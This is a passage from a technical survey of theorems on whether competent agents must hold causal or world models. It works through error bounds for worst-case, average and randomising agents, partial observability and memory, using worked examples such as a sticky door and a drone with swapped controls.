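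A loss can be small compared with the best achievable utility but large compared with the amount at stake. Suppose a covered crop is worth 0.98 instead of 0.6. A farmer who covers it every night never loses more than 0.02, whatever the weather, and doesn't need to know anything about frost. That loss equals the amount at stake, so ξ = 1 and the farmer's decisions carry no information.

The constant in the linear rate can also be large. The proof starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and works backward along the arrows, and errors grow more at each step when the effects are small. Suppose a cause is ten links away from the variable that the utility depends on, and each link halves its effect. The cause then changes the final probability by about a thousandth. An agent that ignores it loses at most about a thousandth of the utility scale, so only a smaller r would require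 the agent to know about it.

For the same reason, the recovered diagram can lack arrows. Richens and Everitt include an arrow only when the error ranges of the relevant estimates do not overlap. Every arrow they recover is therefore real, but they can miss a causal effect about the size of r.

Their simulations measure the loss against the difference in expected utility between the two available decisions, which is the more informative scale. They generated 1,000 very small random environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other. The simulated agent chose at random whenever both decisions were within the permitted loss. Even with a permitted loss as large as 30% of the utility difference, the procedure found the right direction of causation in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing.

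One objection to the theorem is that the agent receives a description of the shift as an input. As *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* points out, real agents have to work out what has changed using sensors that are themselves part of the world. Richens and Everitt reply that adapting to a known shift is easier than adapting to an unknown one, so the harder task requires any knowledge that the easier one does. This is right, because an agent that meets the guarantee without the description would also meet it with the description, by ignoring it. But an agent that often misjudges what has changed may not meet the guarantee, in which case the theorem doesn't apply to it.

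### How a choice reveals a probability

The farmer's decision does not affect the weather, but most agents act repeatedly and change their surroundings. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025, conference version) covers such agents. In this setting, the environment's rules stay fixed and the observer varies the goal instead.

Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens with an unknown probability p and then swings shut. The observer gives the robot a diagnostic goal with two alternatives. It can press a blue button and then push the door N times, succeeding if the door opens at most k times. Or it can press a red button and do the same, succeeding if the door opens more than k times. Once it has pressed a button, the robot can do nothing to influence the count except make all its attempts. Its first action is therefore a bet on how often the door will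 open. (In the formal construction, any two actions can serve as the buttons. The robot can always return for another attempt because every state is reachable from every other.)

Let X be the number of times the door opens. The best possible success rate is P(X ≤ k) after blue and P(X > k) after red, so an optimal robot presses whichever button has the higher probability. The observer repeats the question for k = 0, 1, 2, ... and records the first value, k*, at which the robot presses blue. Such a value always exists because P(X ≤ N) = 1. For an optimal robot, k* is the median of X, which is always within 1 of the average, Np, so k*/N estimates p.

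For example, with ten pushes and p = 0.3, the door opens at most twice with probability 0.38 and at most three times with probability 0.65. An optimal robot switches to blue at k = 3, which gives an estimate of 0.3.

A robot with failure rate δ can switch too early or too late, but only within limits. If it presses blue, it succeeds with probability at most P(X ≤ k), and the guarantee requires this to be at least 1−δ times the probability for red. The same holds the other way round when it presses red. The robot pressed blue at k* and red at k*−1, so

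$$P(X\le k^*)\;\ge\;\frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta}\qquad\text{and}\qquad P(X\ge k^*)\;\ge\;\frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta}.$$

At δ = 0 the right-hand side is one half, which makes k* the median. At δ = 0.5 it is one third, and at δ = 0.9 it is one eleventh. The effect for ten pushes at a door with p = 0.3 is as follows.

| Failure rate δ | Where the robot can switch | Possible estimates of p | Error the theorem allows |
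|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | k = 3 | 0.3 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | k = 2 to 4 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | k = 1 to 5 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.46 |

The last column comes from a general formula. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality states that any random quantity has a probability of at most 1/(1+t²) of exceeding its average by t standard deviations or more, and the same holds for falling below it. If k* is t standard deviations from the average, then

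$$\frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta}\;\le\;\frac{1}{1+t^2},\qquad\text{which simplifies to}\qquad t^2\le\frac{1}{1-\delta}.$$

The standard deviation of X is √(Np(1−p)). Dividing by N turns the distance into an error in the estimate, ε ≤ √(p(1−p)/(N(1−δ))). Each attempt counts as two sub-goals, one for going to the door and pushing it and one for getting the required result, and the button adds one more. The goal depth is therefore n = 2N+1, which gives Theorem 1:

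$$\varepsilon\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state recovers the whole world model. The observer needs to see only the robot's first actions, not its internals or the door. The theorem's premise covers all goals up to depth n, but the proof uses far fewer. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) puts the number on the order of n|A||S|² for |S| states and |A| actions.

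### The bound in numbers

For a transition with p = 0.5, where the formula is least favourable, the following goal depths are enough to guarantee a given accuracy.

| Guaranteed error ε | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51 | 101 | 501 |
| 0.01 | 5,001 | 10,001 | 50,001 |

Making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times the depth. The failure rate δ matters less. Raising it from 0 to 0.01 increases the permitted error by half a percent of its value, so a slightly imperfect agent must know almost as much as a perfect one. But even a perfect agent needs only a rough model if its goals are short. Richens and colleagues prove that an optimal agent need not know the transition probabilities at all if every goal ends after a single step.

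A guaranteed error of 0.5 is vacuous, because guessing 0.5 for every transition probability achieves it without any agent. For p = 0.5, the formula gives 0.5 or worse whenever (n−1)(1−δ) is 2 or less. For an agent with a failure rate of 0.99, the bound at this p is therefore vacuous until the depth exceeds 201.

The bound is also weak for rare transitions. At p = 0.01 and depth 51, the formula allows even a perfect agent an error of about 0.02, twice the probability itself. This partly reflects a limit of the test rather than slack in the formula. If a door opens on average once in a hundred pushes, the most likely result of 25 attempts, with probability 0.78, is that it never opens. A perfect robot therefore presses blue at k = 0, as it would if the door were locked. Its choice changes only at 69 attempts, or depth 139, when at least one opening becomes more likely than none.

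So an agent can perform perfectly on these diagnostic goals without having learned that a rare transition is possible. By the formula, guaranteeing an error no larger than the transition's probability p requires a depth of about 2/p, or two million sub-goals for a one-in-a-million event.

The full premise may require more of the agent than these particular goals test. Suppose the environment also contains a fair coin, and the agent can bet either that the door opens on the next push or that the coin lands heads several times in a row. If p = 0.01, the door is a worse bet than six heads (1 in 64) but a better bet than seven (1 in 128). An agent that chooses correctly in both cases has placed p between 0.008 and 0.016, with a goal of depth 15. Theorem 1 leaves rare events almost unconstrained because its diagnostic goals compare a transition only with itself.

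### Why a perfect agent does better than the formula

At δ = 0, the formula gives an error that shrinks like 1/√n. Richens and colleagues also give a rate of O(δ/√n) + O(1/n) for small δ and large n. At δ = 0, the first term disappears, leaving an error that shrinks much faster, like 1/n. Both rates are correct and come from different steps in the paper's Appendix A.6.

The Chebyshev inequality uses only the average and the standard deviation, so it has to hold for every distribution that shares them, including lopsided ones whose median is a standard deviation from the average. But a binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in repeated attempts, is close to a symmetrical bell curve when there are many attempts, and a bell curve's median and average are equal. The Berry–Esseen theorem limits how far the binomial can differ from the bell curve.

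A small failure rate lowers the threshold from 1/2 to about 1/2 − δ/4. Near its centre a bell curve is steep enough that this moves the switch by only about 0.63δ standard deviations, where the Chebyshev argument allows for at least one. For N attempts, this gives an approximate error of

$$\varepsilon\;\lesssim\;\delta\sqrt{\frac{\pi\,p(1-p)}{8N}}\;+\;\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac12+\sqrt{2\pi}\right).$$

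The first term is the effect of imperfection. The second covers the rounding of k* to a whole number and the remaining difference between the binomial and the bell curve.

With p = 0.5 and δ = 0, the two formulas give similar errors for 25 attempts, 0.10 from Chebyshev and 0.12 from the bell curve. For 2,500 attempts, Chebyshev gives 0.01 and the bell curve gives 0.0012. A perfect agent reveals p to within 0.01 after 100 attempts, because the median is never more than 1 from the average. This takes a depth of 201, compared with 5,001 in the table above. The depths in the table are enough to guarantee the stated accuracy, but a capable agent may reveal p as accurately at far smaller depths.

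### Faster rates from other questions

How much a given failure rate blurs the answer also depends on which diagnostic goals the observer chooses. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, replace "at most k or more than k successes" with "exactly k or exactly k+1". For a failure rate below 0.5 and N attempts, they obtain

$$\varepsilon\;\le\;\frac{1}{2(N+1)(1-2\delta)}\;+\;\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,p(1-p).$$

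With 25 attempts, p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this guarantees an error of at most 0.055, about half the 0.105 that Theorem 1 allows. With 2,500 attempts, Theorem 1 gives the tighter bound, 0.011 compared with 0.031. The second term in the formula of Lu and colleagues does not contain N, so longer goals cannot reduce it. As N grows, neighbouring counts, such as 1,250 and 1,251 successes, become almost equally likely, so an agent that may fail 10% more often than the best does not need to distinguish them.

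The procedure also needs an independent estimate of p, since it certifies a transition only after checking that the true probability lies in the range implied by the agent's choices. Once a transition passes this check, the error bound follows by algebra. The method is useful for auditing an agent in an environment the auditor already understands, but it cannot be used to learn about an unknown one.

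Another option is to ask the agent to choose between an unbroken run of successes and an unbroken run of failures. For such goals, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) proves an error bound of order (log n)/n for any failure rate below 0.5. The agent's imperfection adds little error because the probability of a run falls exponentially with its length. At p = 0.5, halving the chance of completing a run is equivalent to adding one more success to it, whatever its length.

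| The agent's choice | Best chance of success with 25 attempts at p = 0.5 | How the guaranteed error shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| At most k, or more than k, successes (Richens and colleagues) | At least 0.5 | Like 1/√n for fixed δ, faster when δ is near 0 |
| Exactly k, or exactly k+1, successes (Lu and colleagues) | At most 0.16 | Like 1/n, down to a floor proportional to δ |
| A run of successes, or a run of failures (*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*) | 3 in 100 million for runs of 25 | Like (log n)/n for δ below 0.5 |

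The middle column matters because someone has to establish that the agent meets the premise. On a nearly hopeless goal, the failure rate depends on the difference between two tiny probabilities, and confirming by experiment that an agent achieves half of a 3-in-100-million chance would take billions of trials. Theorem 1 gives a slower rate, but people can test its premise. The best agent succeeds at least half the time on the theorem's goals, so a few hundred trials would give a fair estimate of δ.

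### Whether any failure rate below 1 is enough

Theorem 1 seems to imply that even a very poor agent must have an accurate world model, provided its goals are deep enough. An agent with δ = 0.99 may achieve only 1% of the best possible success rate, yet at depth n = 5,001, p can be estimated from its choices to within 0.1. For any fixed δ below 1, the error goes to zero as n grows.

Assuming a fixed failure rate becomes more demanding as depth increases, because the guarantee covers every goal up to depth n. A failure rate of 0.99 at depth 5,001 is a much stronger claim about an agent than the same rate at depth 51. With δₙ as the failure rate at depth n, the error bound approaches zero only when (n−1)(1−δₙ) grows without limit. If the agent's success relative to the best possible is inversely proportional to depth, with 1−δₙ = 10/n, this product stays below 10, and the error bound for p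 = 0.5 never drops below 0.22.

Part of this problem comes from the Chebyshev inequality again, which is especially wasteful when δ is close to 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about the tails of binomial distributions, can replace it in the last step of the proof. The result is

$$\varepsilon\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{\ln\!\big(2/(1-\delta)\big)}{n-1}}.$$

The failure rate now appears inside a logarithm, which greatly changes the depth needed for an error of 0.1 at p = 0.5.

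| Failure rate δ | Depth by Theorem 1 | Depth by Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 501 | 301 |
| 0.99 | 5,001 | 531 |
| 0.999 | 50,001 | 763 |

With this version, δ no longer has to stay fixed. The error still goes to zero if relative success, 1−δₙ, falls like 10/n or any other inverse power of n. If relative success falls exponentially, as it would if the agent lost a constant share γ at every sub-goal, the error levels off near √γ. For a loss of 1% per sub-goal, that is about 0.1.

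Lu and colleagues argue that no imperfect agent can keep a fixed failure rate at every depth. Their proof takes a goal on which the agent's success rate is a fraction γ below the best possible, and builds a longer goal that requires achieving the original goal N times, returning to the starting state in between. The agent's success rate relative to the best possible then falls to (1−γ)^N. With γ = 0.05, for example, 45 repetitions bring it below 0.1, which violates a guarantee of δ = 0.9.

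But their result covers only memoryless policies, whose actions depend on the current state and the goal alone. Such a policy already fails completely on a goal of depth 2, such as pressing the red button in a room and later the blue one in the same room, because it always presses the same button there. The agents in Theorem 1 can use their whole history. The proof also assumes that an agent handles each repetition exactly as it would handle the short goal alone, although it receives the longer goal as input and could behave differently.

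An imperfect agent can have a fixed failure rate. Suppose an agent sometimes makes a poor first choice, but that choice always keeps at least half the best available chance of success, and the agent acts perfectly from then on. Its failure rate is at most 0.5 at every depth, so by Theorem 1 its choices determine every transition probability to any desired precision. This agent errs at most once per goal. An agent that is just as error-prone at every step has no such guarantee, and a low failure rate on short goals does not distinguish the two.

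## Error bounds for average performance, random choices and hidden states

A single goal on which an agent always fails is enough to make a worst-case guarantee uninformative. Suppose a robot performs perfectly on 999 goals but never achieves the thousandth, although a better robot could. Its average failure rate δ̄ is only 0.001, but its worst-case failure rate δ is 1. The error bound in Theorem 1 of Richens and colleagues divides by 1−δ, so it places no limit on the error in this case.

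Trained networks violate this premise more plainly than any other in these theorems. Training lowers an average loss, so it does little to improve performance on goals that rarely come up. Richens and colleagues found that every agent they trained failed completely on some goals, at every goal depth they tested and however much data it had learned from.

A worst-case guarantee is also very hard to check. If testers draw 1,000 goals at random from a large set and find no complete failure, they can be 95% confident only that the agent fails completely on less than 0.3% of the set. A single complete failure anywhere in the set would still make δ equal to 1. The same 1,000 tests would give a good estimate of average performance.

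Lu and colleagues respond by testing one transition at a time, so that a failure elsewhere doesn't matter. They also show that an observer who assumes the agent is competent may recover a model of the wrong world. If the agent fails more often than the observer assumes on every goal in a set, one can construct another world, with different transition probabilities, in which the same behaviour would meet the assumption.

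### What a wrong bet costs

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Aran Nayebi keeps the diagnostic goals about counting successes but requires only a low average failure rate across them. He also allows the agent to choose at random. In the sticky door example, the robot again presses blue to bet that the door will open at most k times in N attempts, and red to bet that it will open more than k times.

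Exactly one of these outcomes will occur, so their probabilities add up to 1, and we can write them as ½+m and ½−m. The margin m is zero when the outcomes are equally likely and ½ when one of them is certain. Suppose the robot presses the worse button with probability w and makes no mistakes afterwards. It succeeds with probability

$$(1-w)\left(\tfrac12+m\right)+w\left(\tfrac12-m\right)=\tfrac12+m-2mw.$$

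The best possible success rate is ½+m, so the failure rate is

$$\delta=\frac{2mw}{\frac12+m}=w\cdot\frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

If a door opens on 30% of pushes, it opens at most three times in ten pushes with probability 0.65, so m = 0.15. A robot that presses the wrong button a fifth of the time succeeds with probability 0.59 instead of 0.65, so its failure rate relative to 0.65 is 0.09.

The identity also works in the other direction. If the margin is at least γ, a failure rate of δ limits the probability of the worse bet to

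$$w\le\frac{\delta}{c(\gamma)},\qquad c(\gamma)=\frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}.$$

For γ = 0.25, where the better outcome has a probability of at least 0.75, c(γ) is 2/3. With a failure rate of 0.05, the robot can then press the wrong button at most 7.5% of the time. Mistakes after the button press can only raise the failure rate, so the limit also holds for robots that make them. When the outcomes are almost equally likely, however, a wrong choice barely raises the failure rate, so a low failure rate does not constrain the choice.

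### Recovering a world model from an average

To estimate p, the probability that the door opens, the observer offers the robot the bet for every threshold k from 0 to N and adds up its probabilities of pressing red. A perfect robot presses red at every threshold below the median count, so the total divided by N is again about p.

An imperfect robot can shift this total by at most w at each threshold. Some thresholds are close calls, with a margin below γ, and there the robot can do anything. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality there are at most 2t_γ√(Np(1−p)) + 2 of them, where

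$$t_\gamma=\sqrt{\frac{1+2\gamma}{1-2\gamma}}.$$

At the other thresholds, the probabilities of the worse bet add up to at most the sum of the failure rates divided by c(γ). Dividing everything by N and averaging over all transitions gives Nayebi's bound:

$$\text{average error}\;\le\;\frac{t_\gamma}{\sqrt N}+\frac{\bar\delta}{c(\gamma)}+O\!\left(\frac1N\right).$$

Here N counts attempts, so the goal depth is 2N+1. Whoever applies the bound can pick any margin γ between 0 and ½; it is not a property of the agent.

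With γ = 0.25, t_γ is 1.73. The figures below are for an average failure rate of 0.05 and omit the last term, which adds a few hundredths at 100 attempts and very little with more attempts.

| Attempts N | Goal depth | t_γ/√N | δ̄/c(γ) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 201 | 0.173 | 0.075 | 0.248 |
| 2,500 | 5,001 | 0.035 | 0.075 | 0.110 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000,001 | 0.002 | 0.075 | 0.077 |

As goals get deeper, the error bound goes to zero under a fixed worst-case guarantee but not under a fixed average, where the second term is 0.075 at every depth. A larger γ lowers that term, but never below δ̄, and raises the first term.

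A sharper proof could not remove this floor. Suppose a robot acts as if the door opened 55% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. With 1,000 attempts, it bets wrongly at the 50 thresholds from 500 to 549 and correctly at the other 951. Its average failure rate is about 0.04, and it stays at or below roughly 0.05 however many attempts the goals involve. So an average failure rate of 0.05 is compatible with an error of 0.05 in the probability at any depth. A worst-case guarantee would exclude this robot, because at threshold 549 it bets on an outcome with less than a one-in-a-thousand chance, giving a failure rate of 0.999.

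### When the average is too easy

The average over transitions causes a more serious problem, because most transitions in a large environment are improbable. In an environment with 20 states, the probabilities of the possible next states after any action add up to 1, so the average transition probability is 0.05. Guessing zero for every transition therefore gives an average error of 0.05 without consulting any agent. With δ̄ = 0.05, Nayebi's bound never falls below 0.05, so it doesn't guarantee a lower error than this guess at any depth.

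In the same environment, a robot that always presses blue, regardless of the goal, has an average failure rate of at most about 0.05, because "at most k" is the better bet at about 95% of the thresholds. This robot is another example of the constant regulator from the Good Regulator theorem. In an environment with 1,000 states, the bound can be informative only if the average failure rate is below 0.001.

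Testers could avoid this by giving more weight to the transitions they care about. The proof bounds the error for each transition separately and takes the average only at the end, so it works for any weighting. But testers would need to know in advance which transitions are likely or important. For the theorems about hidden states, Nayebi excludes the constant policy by requiring each of the two answers to be clearly right in some minimum share of the tests.

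The recovered model also cannot predict what a different action would have done in the same circumstances, however well the agent performs. It predicts only what an action will do. For example, a light might come on half the time, whether or not anyone presses a switch. In one world, a hidden coin toss determines the light and the switch does nothing, while in another, pressing the switch reverses the result of the toss. If the light came on when nobody had pressed the switch, it would still have come on after a press in the first world, but not in the second. Both worlds have the same transition probabilities, so an agent can be perfect on every diagnostic goal without distinguishing them.

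### Agents that choose at random

Many reinforcement-learning methods produce policies that randomise, which Theorem 1 of Richens and colleagues does not cover. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Santiago Cifuentes extends the theorem to such policies but keeps the worst-case guarantee. In his version, the observer looks for the last threshold at which the robot is at least as likely to press red as blue.

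The robot's choice is again uninformative when the two outcomes are almost equally likely. By the one-step identity, a robot with failure rate δ must favour the better button only when the margin exceeds δ/(2(1−δ)). For δ = 0.2 this threshold is 0.125, so the robot must favour the better button whenever the better outcome has a probability above 0.625.

For δ = 0.5 the margin would have to exceed ½, which is impossible. For example, a robot that tosses a fair coin to pick its button picks the right one half the time, so it always has at least half of the best possible chance of success. Its failure rate on the diagnostic goals therefore never exceeds 0.5 at any depth, even though it behaves the same way at every door. A robot that cannot randomise has to choose one button at each threshold, which is why the original theorem works for any δ below 1.

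For δ below ½, Cifuentes proves that

$$\varepsilon\le\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)L}{N}}+\frac{2L}{3N}+\frac1N,\qquad L=\ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}.$$

With δ = 0.2, p = 0.5 and 100 attempts, L = ln(1.6/0.6) = 0.98. The three terms are 0.070, 0.007 and 0.010, so the error is at most about 0.087. The table below compares this bound with the one for an agent that never randomises, for the same p and number of attempts.

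| Failure rate δ | Error bound without randomising | Error bound with randomising |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.056 | 0.087 |
| 0.4 | 0.065 | 0.117 |
| 0.49 | 0.070 | 0.176 |
| 0.5 | 0.071 | none |

For any δ below 0.5, even 0.499, the error still goes to zero as the number of attempts grows. At 0.5 the guarantee disappears. As Cifuentes points out, the cut-off comes from using goals with two alternatives. Goals with more alternatives might make guessing less successful. If the goal offered ten ranges for the count, with a different opening move for each, a robot that picked at random would be only a tenth as likely to succeed as one that knew which range the count would almost certainly fall in. An agent with a failure rate of 0.8 would have to do better than random picking, so its choices would contain some information.

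The constants are pessimistic, as in Theorem 1. For δ = 0.2 and 100 attempts at p = 0.5, the observer's threshold is between 47 and 51 under the exact binomial probabilities, so the error is at most 0.03 rather than 0.087.

To apply either result to an agent that randomises, the observer needs to know the probability of each choice. Many neural networks output these probabilities directly. If a system shows only the action it takes, the observer has to estimate them by posing each goal many times, with the most repetitions for goals where the two buttons are nearly equally attractive.

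### Goals that refer to states the agent cannot see

All of this assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment. Richens and colleagues left open what happens when it doesn't. Cifuentes proves that the bound for randomising agents still holds, with the same numbers, when the agent receives only partial observations. It holds even if every state looks the same, which is odd, because such an agent can never tell which state it is in.

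This is because the diagnostic goals don't require the agent to navigate. After pressing a button, a robot can wander at random. In a finite environment where every state is reachable from every other, it will keep returning to the door and pushing it, with probability 1. The number of times the door opens depends only on p, whether or not the robot notices. The robot's only real decision is still which button to press.

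Cifuentes gives three caveats. The first is that an agent can achieve these goals without knowing it, because the goals refer to the true states. This makes the premise hard to meet. If all states look alike, the agent can never learn p by watching the environment, so it could learn which button is better only from some other signal of success, such as a reward during training.

Second, if the goals refer to observations instead, an agent may not need a model. In the extreme case where every state produces the same observation, the best policy doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody could recover them from the policy. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions would be recoverable in less extreme cases.

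The third caveat is that wandering at random is optimal only because the goals have no deadline, and the result may fail if slow success counts for less. Suppose the door has a two-button lock that opens after 20 correct presses in a row and resets after any mistake. Random pressing takes about two million presses on average to open it. With any serious penalty for delay, the agent would need to know the combination, and its chance of success would depend on much more than p.

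### Bets about what the agent will observe

Nayebi also treats hidden states but has the agent bet on observations. Each test consists of a fixed sequence of actions, which the agent does not choose, and an event that may occur in the observations that follow. Given a history of past observations, the agent bets for or against the event, and then the environment carries out the actions.

If the agent's average failure rate on such bets is low, the one-step identity again limits how often it backs the worse side. This limit is tighter when a larger share of bets are clear. With δ̄ = 0.05 and γ = 0.25, the agent backs the worse side of clear bets at most 15% of the time if half of all bets are clear. If only a tenth are clear, the limit is 75%, which even an agent choosing by coin toss would meet.

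Even perfect bets show only which outcome is more likely. Nayebi's counterexample is equivalent to a sealed box with a light inside. When the box opens, the light will be green forever or red forever, and the agent cannot change the color. Suppose green has probability 0.6. Every test then has probability 0, 0.4, 0.6 or 1, and the right bet is to back the event if it includes the light staying green. The right bets are the same if green has probability 0.9, so no number of bets of this kind can distinguish the two boxes.

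This is consistent with the result of Cifuentes because the environments and the goals differ. The robot can return to its door any number of times, and its goals concern how many times the door will open. With repeated attempts, the size of the probability determines which count is more likely. The box opens only once, so there are no such counts to compare.

*Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, by Goyal and Yadav, restores repetition by letting the observer reset and recreate the same history many times. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the state. The paper shows that an agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must encode a model that predicts its observations. Accepting resets that only come close to the intended situation adds a small, bounded error but greatly reduces the number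 of samples required. The result does not cover agents that are less than optimal.

Nayebi solves this by varying what the agent bets against. The agent can bet on the event, or it can take a lottery ticket that wins with a known probability λ. A perfect agent bets on the event whenever the event is more likely to occur than the ticket is to win. The observer offers K tickets, with winning probabilities spaced evenly between 0 and 1, and records the share that the agent turns down. If there are ten tickets, with probabilities 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, and the event has probability 0.72, a perfect agent turns down seven of them, so the estimate is 0.7.

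An imperfect agent may behave as if the probability were p̂ when it is really p. It then makes the wrong choice for every ticket between the two values and loses the difference between p and λ each time. Averaged over all tickets, the loss is about (p̂−p)²/2, and no other pattern of choices that gives the estimate p̂ loses less, apart from a small correction for the spacing of the tickets. The failure rate is at least as large as this loss, because the best possible success rate is at most 1. The result is

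$$\text{mean squared error}\;\le\;2\bar\delta+\frac{1}{4K^2}.$$

With a single ticket, the bound is 0.25 even for a perfect agent, no better than guessing ½ every time. Ten tickets make the second term negligible for most purposes, but the first term depends only on performance. For δ̄ = 0.05 and K = 10, the bound is 0.1025, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.32. If the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, always guessing ½ would do better. Lowering δ̄ to 0.001 reduces the typical error to 0.07.

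These bets need such a low failure rate because small mistakes raise it only slightly. An agent that mistakes a probability of 0.5 for 0.55 has an average failure rate of about 0.002 on the lottery bets. On the counting bets with many attempts, the same mistake produces an average failure rate of nearly 0.05, because repetition turns a small difference in probability into a near certainty about the count.

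This theorem's premise is also close to its conclusion. The agent's whole task is to bet on an event, and the theorem establishes that an agent that bets well has information about how likely the event is. Nayebi relates the bets to statisticians' methods for eliciting people's probabilities. An evaluator could apply the bets to any history and any event without knowing how the environment works, which is a practical advantage.

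Building one compact model from separate predictions is much harder. Nayebi does so for environments where linear formulas can predict everything else from the probabilities of a few core tests. With ten core tests, five actions and twenty observations, the guarantee requires an average failure rate of roughly 0.00001 or less, even if the core tests are perfectly independent.

### What an agent has to remember

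Sometimes the hidden fact is which of several environments, or domains, the agent is in. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study this case in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* For example, a drone's left and right controls may be swapped. When the drone reaches a fork where it has to fly left, the fork looks the same either way, but the correct command depends on whether the controls are swapped.

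Their theorem assumes that the drone is near-optimal in both domains, meaning that its expected total reward is at most r below the best possible. A reward t steps away is multiplied by β^t (Yamin and colleagues write γ for this discount factor). Any policy this good reaches the fork at step t with probability at least ρ, and the right command there is worth at least Δ more than any wrong one.

If the drone gives a wrong command at the fork with probability η, it loses at least ρβ^tΔη, measured from the start. This cannot exceed r, so

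$$\eta\le\frac{r}{\rho\,\beta^{t}\,\Delta}.$$

The same holds in the other domain, with a limit η̃ that may differ from η because the drone may arrive at a different step. If its memory had the same distribution in both domains, its commands would too, and it couldn't usually be right in both. Yamin and colleagues measure the difference in memory by the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. They prove that this distance is at least 1−η−η̃, where η and η̃ take their largest allowed values.

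For a discount factor of 0.95, a value gap of 1, a shortfall of 0.05 and certain arrival at the same step in both domains, the theorem gives the following:

| Step at which the drone reaches the fork | Weight of the fork at the start | Wrong commands allowed | Guaranteed difference in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 6% | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 14% | 0.72 |
| 40 | 0.13 | 39% | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.05 | all | 0 |

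At step 20, someone who could read the drone's memory could tell the two domains apart at least 86% of the time if both were equally common. The bound becomes vacuous at step 45. At step 60, a drone that always gives the wrong command loses only 0.046, measured from the start, which is within the permitted shortfall.

A discount factor closer to 1 only postpones the problem. At 0.99, the bound becomes vacuous at step 230. Measuring performance from the fork itself would help more, since the fork would then have its full weight however late the drone arrived. This is a stronger assumption, because the drone would have to perform well from the situations it reaches and not just on the whole journey.

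The premise also requires that the drone can find out which domain it is in before it reaches the fork. Yamin and colleagues compare the agent with the best policy for each domain, which can have the right command built in. If nothing before the fork reveals whether the controls are swapped, every drone must guess, and a guess is wrong at least half the time in one of the domains. No drone could then meet the premise at the shortfalls for which the theorem is informative.

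One bit of memory, recording "normal" or "swapped", is enough to satisfy the conclusion, and the drone need not be able to predict anything else about its surroundings. *What Capable Agents Must Know* contains a similar result for average performance on bets. Yamin and colleagues get from memory to a model of the dynamics by also assuming that the memory is sufficient to estimate the value of every action for a family of probe goals, each of which depends only on the next state. Such a memory must already contain most of the information in the transition probabilities, and their first theorem does not show that a near-optimal agent would have one.

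## How broad an agent's competence must be

An agent can perform perfectly on narrow tasks while knowing very little. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) describes loop-free mazes in which keeping to the left wall never fails. That rule would meet even the strictest performance requirement, so only different mazes or tasks could exclude it.

Suppose some of the mazes have loops, and the goal is somewhere in the middle. Keeping to the left wall may now lead back to the starting point, so the system needs some memory of where it has been. Marking the passages it has already used is enough, and this requires no prediction about the passages ahead. If the task is to take the shortest route between any two points of a maze it has explored, the system needs something like a map. All three cases require a 100% success rate, but the knowledge needed is very different.

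Altair's second way of ruling out look-up tables also relied on breadth. *robust finite policies are nontrivially structured*, a post from Dovetail's research fellowship, proves a theorem along these lines. It sums a policy's success probabilities over all starting states and goals as the environment grows. A look-up table has finitely many rows and takes a default action in every case they don't cover, so a policy whose total grows faster than every constant policy's cannot be a table.

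This is a limit theorem, but its proof contains a finite bound. Each row applies to one combination of starting state and goal, and success on that combination adds at most 1 to the total. A table with R rows can therefore beat the best constant policy by at most R. Suppose there are 100,000 combinations, the best constant policy succeeds on 5,000, and a system succeeds on 90,000. A table that did as well would need at least 85,000 rows. However, the theorem guarantees little about the system's structure. The post models policies as finite automata and shows that the automaton must contain at least two loops leading to different actions, a condition the left-wall rule also meets.

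### Perfect one step ahead

A large number of goals doesn't guarantee breadth. If an agent's goals all have the form "be in one of these states at the next step", an environment with 20 states has 2²⁰ possible target sets, so the agent has over a million goals from each starting state. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy can be optimal for all of them and still give no bound on any transition probability.

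The proof, in Appendix B, uses the fact that an optimal agent with a one-step goal takes whichever action is most likely to reach the target set, so its policy is just a list of the best action for each state and target set. In some environments, all actions have the same effect. For example, a light in a room might come on with probability p whichever of two buttons the agent presses. Every action is optimal there, so every possible list is an optimal policy, whatever the value of p. An observer who has only the list cannot rule out this environment, so p could be anything from 0 to 1.

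Even when the buttons work, an optimal agent's choices on one-step goals show only which action is better, not how likely either is to succeed. If the light comes on with probability 0.02 after blue and 0.01 after red, the agent presses blue to get light and red to avoid it. It would do the same if the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.98.

The diagnostic goals in Theorem 1 avoid this problem because the first action is a bet on the outcome of a later action. If a robot must bet on whether the sticky door will open, its bet reveals whether p is above one half, even when the door is pushed only once. A one-step goal ends with the first action, so there is no later outcome to bet on.

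### How many goals the proofs need

Theorem 1 assumes that the agent is competent at all goals up to depth n. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* points out that the number of these goals grows doubly exponentially, roughly like $2^{2^{n|S||A|}}$ for |S| states and |A| actions, because a goal can combine any number of alternative sequences. Cifuentes instead uses bets on unbroken runs, which have only two alternatives each, so the number of goals is singly exponential, roughly $2^{2n|S||A|}$.

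The table gives the numbers for 20 states, 5 actions and depth 50.

| Goals the agent must be good at | Number of goals | What its policy reveals |
|---|---|---|
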